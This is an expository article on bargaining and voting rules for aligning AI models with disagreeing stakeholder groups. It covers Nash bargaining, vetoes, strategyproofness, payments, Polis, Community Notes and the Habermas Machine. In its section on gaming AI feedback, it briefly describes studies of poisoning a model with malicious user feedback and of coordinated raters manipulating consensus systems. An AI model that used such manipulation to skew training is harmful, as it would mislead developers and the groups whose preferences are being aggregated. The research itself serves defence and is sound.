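A party can strengthen its position by improving its fallback, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) observes. Suppose Small comes to value the refusal at d instead of 4, perhaps because it wants AI systems to stay out of politics. The product is 10 × (5 − d) for B and 4 × (6 − d) for C, so C overtakes B once d exceeds about 4.33, even though nobody's opinion of B or C has changed. Randomising makes the shift gradual. B's share falls from 67 per cent at d = 4 to 50 per cent at d = 4.33 and zero at d = 5.33.

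The next table applies Nash's solution to several possible disagreement points. As before, the reference model gives A and B equally often.

| Disagreement point | Value to Large, Middle and Small | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4, 4, 4 | B in 67% of replies, C in 33% |
| Reference model | 9.5, 6.5, 3 | the reference model stays |
| A separate model for each group, as good as a shared one | 10, 7, 6 | no shared model |
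| A separate model for each group, 2 points worse | 8, 5, 4 | B |
| Each group's lowest score on the menu | 4, 4, 1 | B |

The reference model is a convenient baseline because preference training already uses it, but here it preserves Large's advantage, since even a mixture of answers can't improve on it for all three groups. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) favours building group welfare into the reward model over preserving a baseline, and suggests Nash or egalitarian objectives. Those objectives avoid the problem only if the developer doesn't measure gains from the same baseline.

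Separate models make sense as a disagreement point if groups care only about the answers their own members receive. If separate models are as good as a shared one, each group gets its favourite answer and has no reason to share. If they are worse, perhaps because each has less money and data, a shared model can benefit everybody. With a loss of 2 points, for example, B is worth 1 point more to each group than a separate model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a similar baseline in an optimisation method, which first finds the outcome when each objective is pursued without regard to the others and then uses bargaining to improve on it. For stakeholder groups, though, this baseline favours whichever group could afford the best model on its own.

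Measuring gains from each group's lowest score is easy to distort when the menu can grow, although it looks neutral. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) measures Nash welfare this way in two-player games. Suppose the developer adds an answer that Small scores −5 and the others score at least 4. Small's gains become 6 from A, 10 from B and 11 from C. The products are then 108, 100 and 44, so A wins, and Small has lost its protection because the menu now includes an answer it considers even worse.

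Despite the drawbacks described earlier, a refusal is the most defensible of these baselines for contested opinion questions because it doesn't build in one group's preferred answer.

### When the parties want different rules

Several solutions can seem fair, and groups may insist on different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with AI agents that different owners train separately. In one game, two agents each choose between two options. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Adding up the payoffs favours the first option, and maximising the lower payoff favours the second. Maximising Nash's product favours a shared coin toss between the two options, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, compared with 4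 for either option.

Agents trained separately cooperated well in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse even when they had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents several acceptable rules and let them switch. Cooperation failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited, since it will end up following whichever of its acceptable rules a stubborn partner insists on. In the basic-income example, Large would prefer to add up scores, which selects B, while Small would prefer the egalitarian solution, which selects C. Both answers are better for everyone than a refusal, but if each group vetoes the other's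 rule, they get a refusal. A developer who adopts bargaining therefore has to settle the rule before the groups see which answers it selects.

### Learning the groups' preferences

So far the scores have been known. Zhong and colleagues ask how well a system can do if it has to learn them from comparisons. Their method fits a reward model for each party, assuming that all the parties' judgements depend on a few shared dimensions. It then gives each policy the lowest welfare that is still plausible given the data, and picks the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result falls short of the best possible welfare by at most a constant times

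C × √[(r² + f·r²·log f / k + log(k/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, k the number of parties, f the number of features the reward models use, and r the number of shared dimensions. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the best policy gives. Quadrupling the data halves the bound.

The same bound applies to the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives, so on this analysis the developer can choose among them on ethical grounds without needing more data. Zhong and colleagues also prove that the policy chosen for Nash welfare is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy could raise one party's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. Learning the parties' preferences together helps only if r² is much smaller than both k and f, which is hardly possible with only three groups.

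The method was tested on simulated data with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers to each. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons fell well short of the best Nash welfare however much data it had, even when every party counted equally. Fitting a separate model for each party worked better with more data but always did worse than the joint method. The policy chosen for Nash welfare also beat the single model on average welfare and on the welfare of the worst-off party. The theory assumes that reward is linear in known features, that each comparison is labelled with the party that made it, and that nobody answers strategically.

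The main version of the method multiplies the parties' average scores, after adding a constant that makes them all positive. It uses no disagreement point, so it isn't a bargain in the sense used above. On the running example's scores, such a product is 70 for A and 64 for a refusal, so Small loses its veto. The choice of constant can also change the result, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. With population shares as exponents, B has the highest product, but A overtakes it if the developer adds 20 to every score. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe a bargaining version that subtracts each party's own baseline. This removes the dependence on the constant and restores the veto.

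### Training language models on a product

Some recent work trains language models on products of this kind, though the parties are rarely groups of people. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the user's welfare by the model's "welfare" and takes the square root. Both welfare scores include answer quality and brevity. The user's score also includes speed, and the model's includes the quality of its reasoning about the interaction as a game. Compared with the baselines, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety scored 7.2 per cent higher on the welfare measure, and satisfaction in a user study was 11.3 per cent higher. The welfare gain is partly a result of training on the measure itself. Because both scores reward good, short answers, the experiment provides little evidence about how multiplying welfare scores handles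 real conflict.

Another method applies Nash bargaining to each training step. For each objective, there is a direction of change in the model's parameters that would improve it. The algorithm looks for a small step that improves every objective, and the disagreement point is no change. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested this and eight other methods on language models trained to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On one small Qwen model, the bargaining method made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On a newer Qwen model of similar size, it improved all three objectives. Results depended more on the model than on the method. Part of the difficulty may be that the disagreement point moves, so once accuracy has fallen, the next step only has to improve on the lower level.

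The product of gains is also hard to optimise when a model starts below a group's baseline, because the logarithm of a negative gain is undefined. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD* replaces each gain g with log(1 + exp(g)), which is always positive and close to g when g is large. This keeps training stable but weakens the veto. In the running example, A would then rank above the refusal, because Small's loss of 3 becomes a positive number near zero, which the other groups' gains can outweigh.

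Nash's solution can also emerge without anyone aiming for it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that developers repeatedly retrain on outputs selected using different preferences. When two preferences were close together, the model settled on a single compromise. When they were far apart, it ended up serving each in proportion to its weight. Maximising a weighted Nash product gives the same result if each group values only its own kind of output. With weights of 85 and 15 per cent, for example, the product is highest when the outputs divide 85 to 15. The minority then keeps a 15 per cent share but has no veto over the other 85 per cent.

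*S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining differently, to divide credit among the parts of a response. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on the product of gains for real groups who object to each other's preferred answers.

Nash learning from human feedback uses a different idea of Nash's, the equilibrium of a game, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses this family of methods. The players are competing policies, not stakeholder groups, so there is no disagreement point and nobody holds a veto.

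### Do people prefer sums or products?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's judgements. Participants in the US imagined a health department choosing among three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by 101 dollars for two groups and 1 dollar for the third, while another cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. Participants saw a chart showing the sum as area, a chart showing the product as volume, both charts or neither, with 102 participants in each condition.

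The table shows their choices in scenarios where the two rules disagreed, with 216 responses in each condition. Random guessing would match each rule 33 per cent of the time.

| Visual aid | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% |

The charts don't seem to have created the preference for the product, since it was strongest with the chart that illustrated the sum. Without a chart, only 42 per cent chose the proposal that both rules favoured when the rules agreed, so many people apparently found the task confusing.

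The main scenarios can't show that people judge proposals by multiplying the groups' gains, however. They used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With three equal groups, the two rules can then have different clear winners only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third 1. The worst-off-group rule and a simple taste for equality also favour the first proposal. Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point at 1, so the second proposal leaves one group with no gain, and some participants may have rejected it for that reason alone. Asking for the best "compromise" instead of the best policy could also have encouraged them to reject it.

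Other comparisons in the study support the product more specifically. Participants also favoured it in scenarios with randomly chosen values, and preferred its choices to those of the worst-off-group rule and of sums with a penalty for inequality. GPT-4, released in 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where both rules agreed, GPT-4 chose their shared answer more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Smaller models were closer to guessing. Newer models could well behave differently.

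The choice between a sum and a product may rarely matter in practice. The two rules disagreed in 17 per cent of the randomly generated scenarios, but in at most 1 per cent of cases in two real datasets, one of them from the Moral Machine. The study reports 15 per cent for a third dataset, but the counts it gives, 1,521 of 98,694, come to 1.5 per cent.

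## Can groups gain by misreporting?

The comparison of rules so far used the groups' true scores and thresholds. In practice, a developer sees only what the groups report, and a group that understands the rule may get a better result by misreporting. Whether it can depends largely on how many answers the system chooses among.

### One proposal against a fixed fallback

Suppose the system writes one answer, asks each group to accept or reject it, and refuses to answer if any group rejects it. A group then does best to accept exactly when it prefers the answer to the refusal:

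1. If another group rejects the answer, the system refuses whatever this group reports.
2. If all the others accept, this group's report decides between the answer and the refusal.
3. Honesty therefore gets the group what it prefers whenever its report matters, and costs nothing when it doesn't.

Honesty is a weakly dominant strategy here. No other strategy does better, whatever the other groups do, and every other strategy sometimes does worse. A group can therefore choose honesty without knowing what the others want.

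The argument fails if the system tries again after a rejection. Small prefers B, the hesitant endorsement, to a refusal, but it might reject B anyway, hoping the next answer will be C, the balanced summary.

### Several proposals

Groups have the same incentive to misreport when there are several possible answers, because vetoing one can lead to another that they like better. Suppose the system picks the permitted answer with the highest population-weighted average. If every group honestly reports a threshold of 4, B, C and R pass and B wins, which gives Small 5. If Small instead claims a threshold of 6, only C passes, so Small gets 6 and Large drops from 9 to 6.

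Large can respond by claiming a threshold of 9, which vetoes C. No option then passes, so every group gets 4 from the refusal. The table shows the result of each combination, with the true scores of Large, Middle and Small in brackets.

| | Large reports 4 | Large reports 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Small reports 4 | B (9, 6, 5) | B (9, 6, 5) |
| Small reports 6 | C (6, 6, 6) | refusal (4, 4, 4) |

Once Small has committed to 6, Large only hurts itself by claiming 9. Large gains from the claim if it makes it first and Small believes that Large won't back down, because Small then does better to report 4 and accept B. The advantage goes to whichever group can commit first. If both try at once, they get a refusal, although all three groups prefer either B or C to a refusal.

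Lying is also risky for Small if it has to set its threshold before it knows the menu. If Large is honest and C is on the menu, claiming 6 gains Small one point. If C is missing, Small gets a refusal instead of B and loses one point. So lying raises Small's expected score only if C is more likely than not to be on the menu.

Changing the second rule changes who has a reason to lie. If the system picks the permitted answer whose lowest score is highest, it picks C when every group reports honestly. Large can then claim a threshold of 9, which leaves B as the only permitted answer and raises Large's score from 6 to 9.

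### Misreporting without a threshold

Under a weighted sum with no vetoes, A, the flat endorsement, wins if every group reports honestly. Small can make B win instead by reporting A as 0 rather than 1 and B as 10 rather than 5. A's weighted sum then falls from 7.9 to 7.75 and B's rises from 7.65 to 8.4. Small's true score for the outcome rises from 1 to 5.

Large can reverse the result by reporting B as 0. Exaggerating scores can't cause a deadlock, so the groups have less reason to avoid it than they do with thresholds. If every group gives its favourite a 10 and everything else a 0, the weighted sum becomes a vote by population, and A wins with 85 per cent.

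Nash bargaining rewards a group for appearing to gain little. Compared with a refusal, Small actually gains 1 point from B and 2 from C. If it reports a gain of only 0.5 from B, B's product falls from 10 to 5, below C's 8, so C wins. If the system may randomise, the same lie cuts B's share of replies from 67 to 33 per cent. Large can retaliate by understating its gain from C. If each group keeps lowering the gains it reports, neither answer will appear to benefit everyone, and the groups will get the refusal.

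Ordinary preference training can be manipulated too, because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers. In the earlier society of 100 people, honest comparisons make b the Borda winner, although sixty people prefer a to b and b to c. If those sixty claim to prefer c to b, b's score drops from 70 to 40 per cent and a wins with 60 per cent. A majority that exploits the rule can therefore remove the Borda count's tendency to favour widely tolerable answers.

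### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Suppose a rule doesn't randomise, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. The same is true if voters give scores instead of rankings. The theorem doesn't apply to a vote on one proposal, because only two outcomes are possible.

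Rules that randomise are slightly less restricted. According to a later theorem of Gibbard's, a strategyproof randomised rule must be a lottery over rules that are each either a dictatorship or limited to choosing between two fixed options.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule for AI. The system picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so nobody could gain by lying. On the basic-income question, however, this rule produces the same mix of A and C as the population-weighted core for whole policies. This mix leaves Small worse off than a refusal would.

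A lottery over fixed pairs can guard against misreporting while keeping the veto. The developer could draw A, B or C at random and let the groups accept it or take the refusal. Small would veto A, so the average scores would be 6.33 for Large, 5.33 for Middle and 5 for Small. With honest reports and the full menu, B gives them 9, 6 and 5, so the lottery lowers Large's score a lot and leaves Small's unchanged. A developer can implement the lottery by generating one answer per prompt and never retrying, but that gives up the larger menus that make agreement more likely.

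### The cost of strategyproofness

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to preference training and shows by example that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. One labeler scores answer a at 0.5 and answer b at 0.75, and another scores them at 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks a, because its lowest score is higher. But the first labeler can lower their reported score for a to 0 by claiming to dislike a feature that only a has. The method then picks b, which the first labeler truly scores at 0.75, instead of a, which they score at 0.5.

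The same lie works against the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues when it maximises total welfare. In that example, the two labelers' true scores add up to 1 for a and 0.75 for b, and the lie lowers a's apparent total to 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest labeler can destroy nearly all the achievable welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody and that only the labeler's preferred answer has.

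Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the total value to labelers, since any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total when there are k labelers. Suppose there are ten labelers and the rule always picks the first labeler's favourite answer. That labeler values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The rule picks A, worth about 1 in total, even though B is worth 9.99. Randomising doesn't improve the worst case. If each labeler has a different favourite but all share an almost equally good second choice, a random dictator rule, which picks a randomly chosen labeler's favourite, never selects that second choice.

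These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. In the running example, obeying Large gives A, which has the highest population-weighted average. But a developer can't promise both honest reports and a near-optimal result without knowing more about the groups' preferences.

### Medians and single scales

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also assume that each labeler's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as caution or length. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

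Medians resist exaggeration. Suppose five labelers give caution weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 6. Both the median and the average are 1. If the labeler at 6 claims 1,000 instead, the median stays at 1 but the average jumps to about 200. The labeler at −3 can change the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would raise it further from −3.

If the algorithm had the exact value of every reported weight, honesty would be a dominant strategy. The algorithm has to estimate the weights from comparisons, so a labeler may still gain a little by lying, but the maximum gain halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples. The result also approaches the best possible average as the number of labelers grows, provided each supplies enough comparisons.

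The guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This is plausible for caution and humour, but less plausible for endorsing a policy and staying neutral about it. Each labeler's comparisons must also cover every kind of policy the system might adopt, not just the best one. Even then, using the median does not protect minorities. With three groups, any two that want to move a feature in the same direction outvote the third, however strongly it objects.

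A veto rule can be strategyproof if the options lie on a single scale. Suppose groups are deciding how much an AI agent may spend without asking, with zero as the fallback. Each group names its ideal limit, and the system applies the lowest. If one group's ideal is 20 dollars and another's is 50, the second group can't raise the limit above 20, and naming less than 20 would move it further from 50. The first group already has its ideal limit, so it has no reason to misreport.

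The basic-income answers form such a scale, in the order A, B, C, R. No group's scores rise in either direction from its favourite. The system could ask each group for its favourite and choose the one nearest the refusal. Large and Middle would name A, Small would name C, and the system would give C. No group could gain by lying, and all three would get more than 4. But C's population-weighted average score is 6, compared with 7.65 for B. The rule would also no longer guarantee that lying doesn't help if some group preferred both A and C to B, perhaps because it likes either a clear stance or real balance but dislikes hedging.

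### Paying groups to be honest

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share the cost of training one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and its reward model. The developer maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

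Sun and colleagues find that without payments, honesty is almost never a group's best strategy. If a group scores at least two responses differently and gives no response a zero, it can always do strictly better by understating its score for its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. If that score is already zero, lying still helps under a technical condition that the researchers think is very likely to hold.

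Such lies always benefit the group that tells them, because training shifts probabilities gradually and even a small lie has some effect. Suppose the developer trains on the population-weighted average with β = 1, and the reference model was equally likely to give A, B, C or R. If all groups report honestly, the trained model gives A in 51 per cent of replies and Small gets an average of 3.01. If Small reports A as 0 instead of 1, A's share falls to 48 per cent and Small's average rises to 3.17.

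The remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss that its participation causes the others. The charge is

(the others' total if the developer had trained without this group) − (the others' total under the actual model).

Suppose the system simply picks the option with the highest weighted sum, and one point of that sum is worth one unit of money. Without Small, the system would choose A, and Large and Middle would get a weighted total of 7.75. If Small lies to get B, their total falls to 6.9, so Small pays the 0.85 difference. Moving from A to B is worth only 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 to Small, so it no longer gains by lying.

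Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2-7B with two simulated groups. In the first task, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. In the second, one valued the quality of summaries and the other their faithfulness. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. With payments, honest reporting gave the highest net benefit in every case tested.

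Payments suit hospitals that already share a bill better than groups that disagree about religion or politics. The amount a group would pay to avoid an answer depends on its wealth as well as on how much the answer hurts it. Honest reporting alone doesn't protect a group from an answer it dislikes. In the example, Small reports its scores honestly, pays nothing and gets A. To avoid A, it would have to pay more than the change is worth to it.

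Calculating the charges also requires the developer to train one extra model for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during training instead, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make some payments negative. They also prove that, for common training penalties, any other payment scheme that ensures honesty can differ from theirs only by amounts that don't depend on a group's own report, so a developer has little freedom to design a gentler one. The method relies on adding up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't carry over to Nash bargaining, the worst-off-group rule or a unanimity rule, none of which do this.

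### Strategic juries

Strategic voting can cause mistakes even if everybody wants the same result. In a criminal trial, the jurors may all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but interpret the evidence differently. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can make jurors more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

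Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent might reason that, in that case, eleven other people saw signs of guilt and are probably right. Suppose each juror's impression is correct 70 per cent of the time, and half of all defendants are guilty. If the other eleven jurors vote honestly and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1, even after counting the doubter's own impression, so the doubter should vote to convict. But if every doubter reasons this way, a unanimous vote no longer means that twelve people saw signs of guilt.

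In equilibrium, doubters vote to convict 31 per cent of the time with three jurors, 65 per cent with six and 82 per cent with twelve. The table shows the resulting chance of convicting an innocent defendant if jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not.

| Jurors | Unanimity, honest votes | Unanimity, strategic votes | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 19% | 7% |
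| 12 | under 0.001% | 21% | 4% |

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six people, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Yet the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people sometimes make errors. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction.

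Later work also suggests that the problem is smaller than the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, found that people vote strategically but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defended unanimity with a model that allows for mistrials and communication between jurors.

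The same reasoning could affect an AI system if the groups share a goal but have different information, for example when ten panels check whether a medical answer is safe. A panel with a slight doubt might accept the answer because its veto would matter only if the other nine had found no problem. The developer can reduce this risk by collecting the panels' evidence separately from their vetoes. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, tests a rule of this kind, majority rule with veto power. Voters can support, oppose or veto a proposal, which passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. The rule did better than ordinary unanimity because voters could express doubt without blocking the proposal. But the results also suggest that how a developer describes such a rule to voters can significantly affect the outcome.

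### Defences

Limiting the number of vetoes makes some lies backfire. Suppose Small may veto only one answer about basic income. If it vetoes A, the weighted sum picks B and Small gets 5. If it vetoes B in the hope of getting C, A wins and Small gets 1. Small therefore vetoes A, the answer that harms it most. With two vetoes, it could remove both A and B and get C.

Limiting vetoes doesn't remove every opportunity to gain by misreporting, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. In Mueller's procedure, each group strikes one answer. If Small goes first and Large honestly strikes R before Middle's turn, C could win. Large does better to strike C, because Middle will certainly strike R, and B then wins. When a veto budget covers many prompts, opponents could also provoke a group into using up its vetoes early.

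Developers could also require a reason for each veto. Others can check whether an answer contains an invented fact or a slur, and they would immediately reject the CoVal participant's "we all deserve good things." Objections based on values are harder to test. Small could truthfully object that B takes a side, even if its real aim was to get C. Developers could discourage such excuses by applying each reason consistently. If Small can block B for taking a side, they should also block one-sided answers that Small likes. Somebody still has to decide which answers a reason covers, and that person gains power over the result.

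The developer could estimate thresholds from people's behaviour instead of asking for them. Rho and Lee's method already infers acceptability from how often annotators reject every response on offer. If the annotators are a random sample of a group's members, each has little influence on the estimated threshold and so little reason to lie. A leadership that reports one number for the whole group has much more to gain from lying. But behaviour can also mislead. People often put up with answers they object to, and members who learn how the developer uses their choices can coordinate them.

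Keeping the menu secret also discourages misreporting, because a group that doesn't know whether C will be available takes a risk by inflating its threshold. Keeping the rule secret would make lying even harder, but outsiders couldn't then check whether the developer had honoured a veto.

### Have real groups gamed AI feedback?

There seems to be no documented case of a stakeholder group misreporting its preferences to change how a developer trains an AI model. The evidence comes mainly from proofs, simulations and demonstrations by researchers. For example, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

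The closest large-scale comparison is Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, which resembles requiring both political camps to accept it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could block nearly all helpful notes with a particular slant while barely affecting other notes. The share needed is lower when raters are polarised or choose which notes to rate based on slant.

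*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite attack, in which coordinated accounts imitate people with different views and then all support the same note. In simulations on X's real data, a small number of such accounts could push some weaker notes over the threshold. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. An AI developer could similarly compare a group's reported threshold with the answers of randomly chosen members.

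Truong and colleagues also cite reports of politically motivated down-rating by real contributors. The extent of such down-rating is hard to measure, because someone who rates an opponent's note as unhelpful may sincerely think it is. The lack of known cases in AI feedback is only weak evidence that groups would be honest, because annotators usually don't know how a developer will combine their answers, and groups without a formal veto have no threshold to inflate.

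## What have trials with real people found?

No published trial seems to have given stakeholder groups a strict veto over what a language model may say. The closest is a training experiment with raters in the US and Germany, where one condition removed an example from the training data if even one rating differed. Two projects required agreement across groups less strictly: the public constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, produced in 2023, and X's Community Notes.

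The other work used no unanimity or veto rule and serves as a comparison. The Habermas Machine chooses statements by majority contests. OpenAI asked the public how its models should behave and then made the decisions itself. Two studies from 2026 had no live participants. One simulated a voting jury, and the other examined which rule language models apply when nobody specifies one.

### Polis and the public constitution

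On Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software sorts participants into clusters with similar voting records. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each cluster is to agree, and multiplies the estimates:

score = product over all clusters of (members who agree + 1) / (members who voted + 2).

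Suppose the three groups in the running example are the clusters, and 100 people vote on how a chatbot should answer the question about basic income.

| Statement | Large (60 votes) | Middle (25 votes) | Small (15 votes) | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should say that a basic income would help | 60 agree | 25 agree | 0 agree | 85% | 0.06 |
| It should give both sides | 48 agree | 20 agree | 12 agree | 80% | 0.47 |

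The first statement has more supporters but a far lower score, because Small's estimate is only 1/17. The score is a product of numbers below 1, so it can't exceed 1/17 however strongly the other clusters support the statement. The added 1 and 2 keep the score above zero and pull estimates based on few votes towards a half. If only three members of Small had voted, all against, their estimate would be 1/5, whereas with 150 votes, all against, it would be below 0.01.

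The score is therefore another soft veto, much like the product of approval probabilities that Wang and colleagues used in training. It becomes a hard veto only if the organisers set a cutoff that no statement can reach without support from every cluster. A fixed cutoff also gets stricter as the number of clusters grows. A statement that 80 per cent of every cluster supports scores about 0.64 with two clusters and 0.33 with five. As Chooi and colleagues point out, this kind of ranking uses only clusters fixed in advance, so a minority that the software doesn't place in its own cluster gets no special protection.

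Anthropic used Polis to choose principles for training a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. They could vote on proposed rules and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 35 votes per participant, so the typical participant voted on only a small fraction of the statements.

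Polis found two opinion clusters, which agreed about most statements. Statements that put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, did not win enough support in both clusters to enter the constitution. The process is only partly a kind of majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes it that way. A statement with 90 per cent support in a cluster of 700 people and 20 per cent in a cluster of 300 has 69 per cent support overall, but its Polis score is only about 0.18.

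Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. This is a small piece of evidence about which fallback to choose, since the public's rules produced a model that refused less.

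The experiment can't show that agreement across clusters caused any of this, because it compared two lists of principles rather than two ways of choosing a list. Nobody trained a third model on the statements with the largest overall majorities. Participants also didn't write the final text. Four of the researchers converted the public statements into principles a model could train on (Huang and colleagues), which gave them discretion over wording and over which statements to merge. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the public's list as a whole remained an experiment.

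### Community Notes

Community Notes has run for years on a very large platform, so it provides the best evidence of what a demand for cross-group agreement does in regular use. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful, but nobody tells the algorithm who belongs to which camp. It infers each rater's leaning from past ratings, and fits this model to all of them:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

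X's main rule shows a note if its helpfulness term reaches 0.40. Take a baseline of 0.3, two camps with leanings of +1 and −1, and raters who are all equally generous. Suppose a partisan note gets an average rating of 0.9 from one camp and 0.1 from the other. The model explains most of that by giving the note a leaning of 0.4, which leaves it a helpfulness of 0.2, so X doesn't show it. A note that gets 0.8 from both camps has no leaning and a helpfulness of 0.5, and X shows it. If nine raters in ten belong to the first camp, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.82, but its helpfulness is still 0.2. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates when ratings are few, and applies further checks.)

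The formula does not give each camp a veto. A note with an average rating of 1.0 from one camp and 0.45 from the other has a helpfulness of 0.425 and passes, although the second camp's average is below a half. The formula also accounts for only one line of disagreement. If a religious minority dislikes a note for reasons unrelated to that line, its low ratings count like any others, so a small minority has little effect.

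Notes reduce the spread of the posts they correct. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent after a note appeared. Chooi and colleagues cite this work as a success for the approach. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

The delay comes partly from the rule, since X has to wait for enough ratings from both camps. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent of them never appeared publicly on X. The average wait for notes that did appear fell from over 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025. The 90 per cent includes poor notes and notes that hardly anyone rated, so it is not a rate of deadlock. Whenever a note isn't shown,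 though, the post stays up without a correction, which suits the post's author.

A filter that uses reward models would avoid this delay, but it would lose the ratings of the actual text by real people from both camps, which make Community Notes credible. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI systems write notes and human raters decide whether to show them. This is probably the closest thing in regular use to a cross-group test of AI outputs, though it covers one narrow kind of text and uses the soft test described above.

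### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model used these to draft group statements. Participants ranked the drafts, criticised the winning draft and then ranked revised versions. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to converge during the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample gave similar results.

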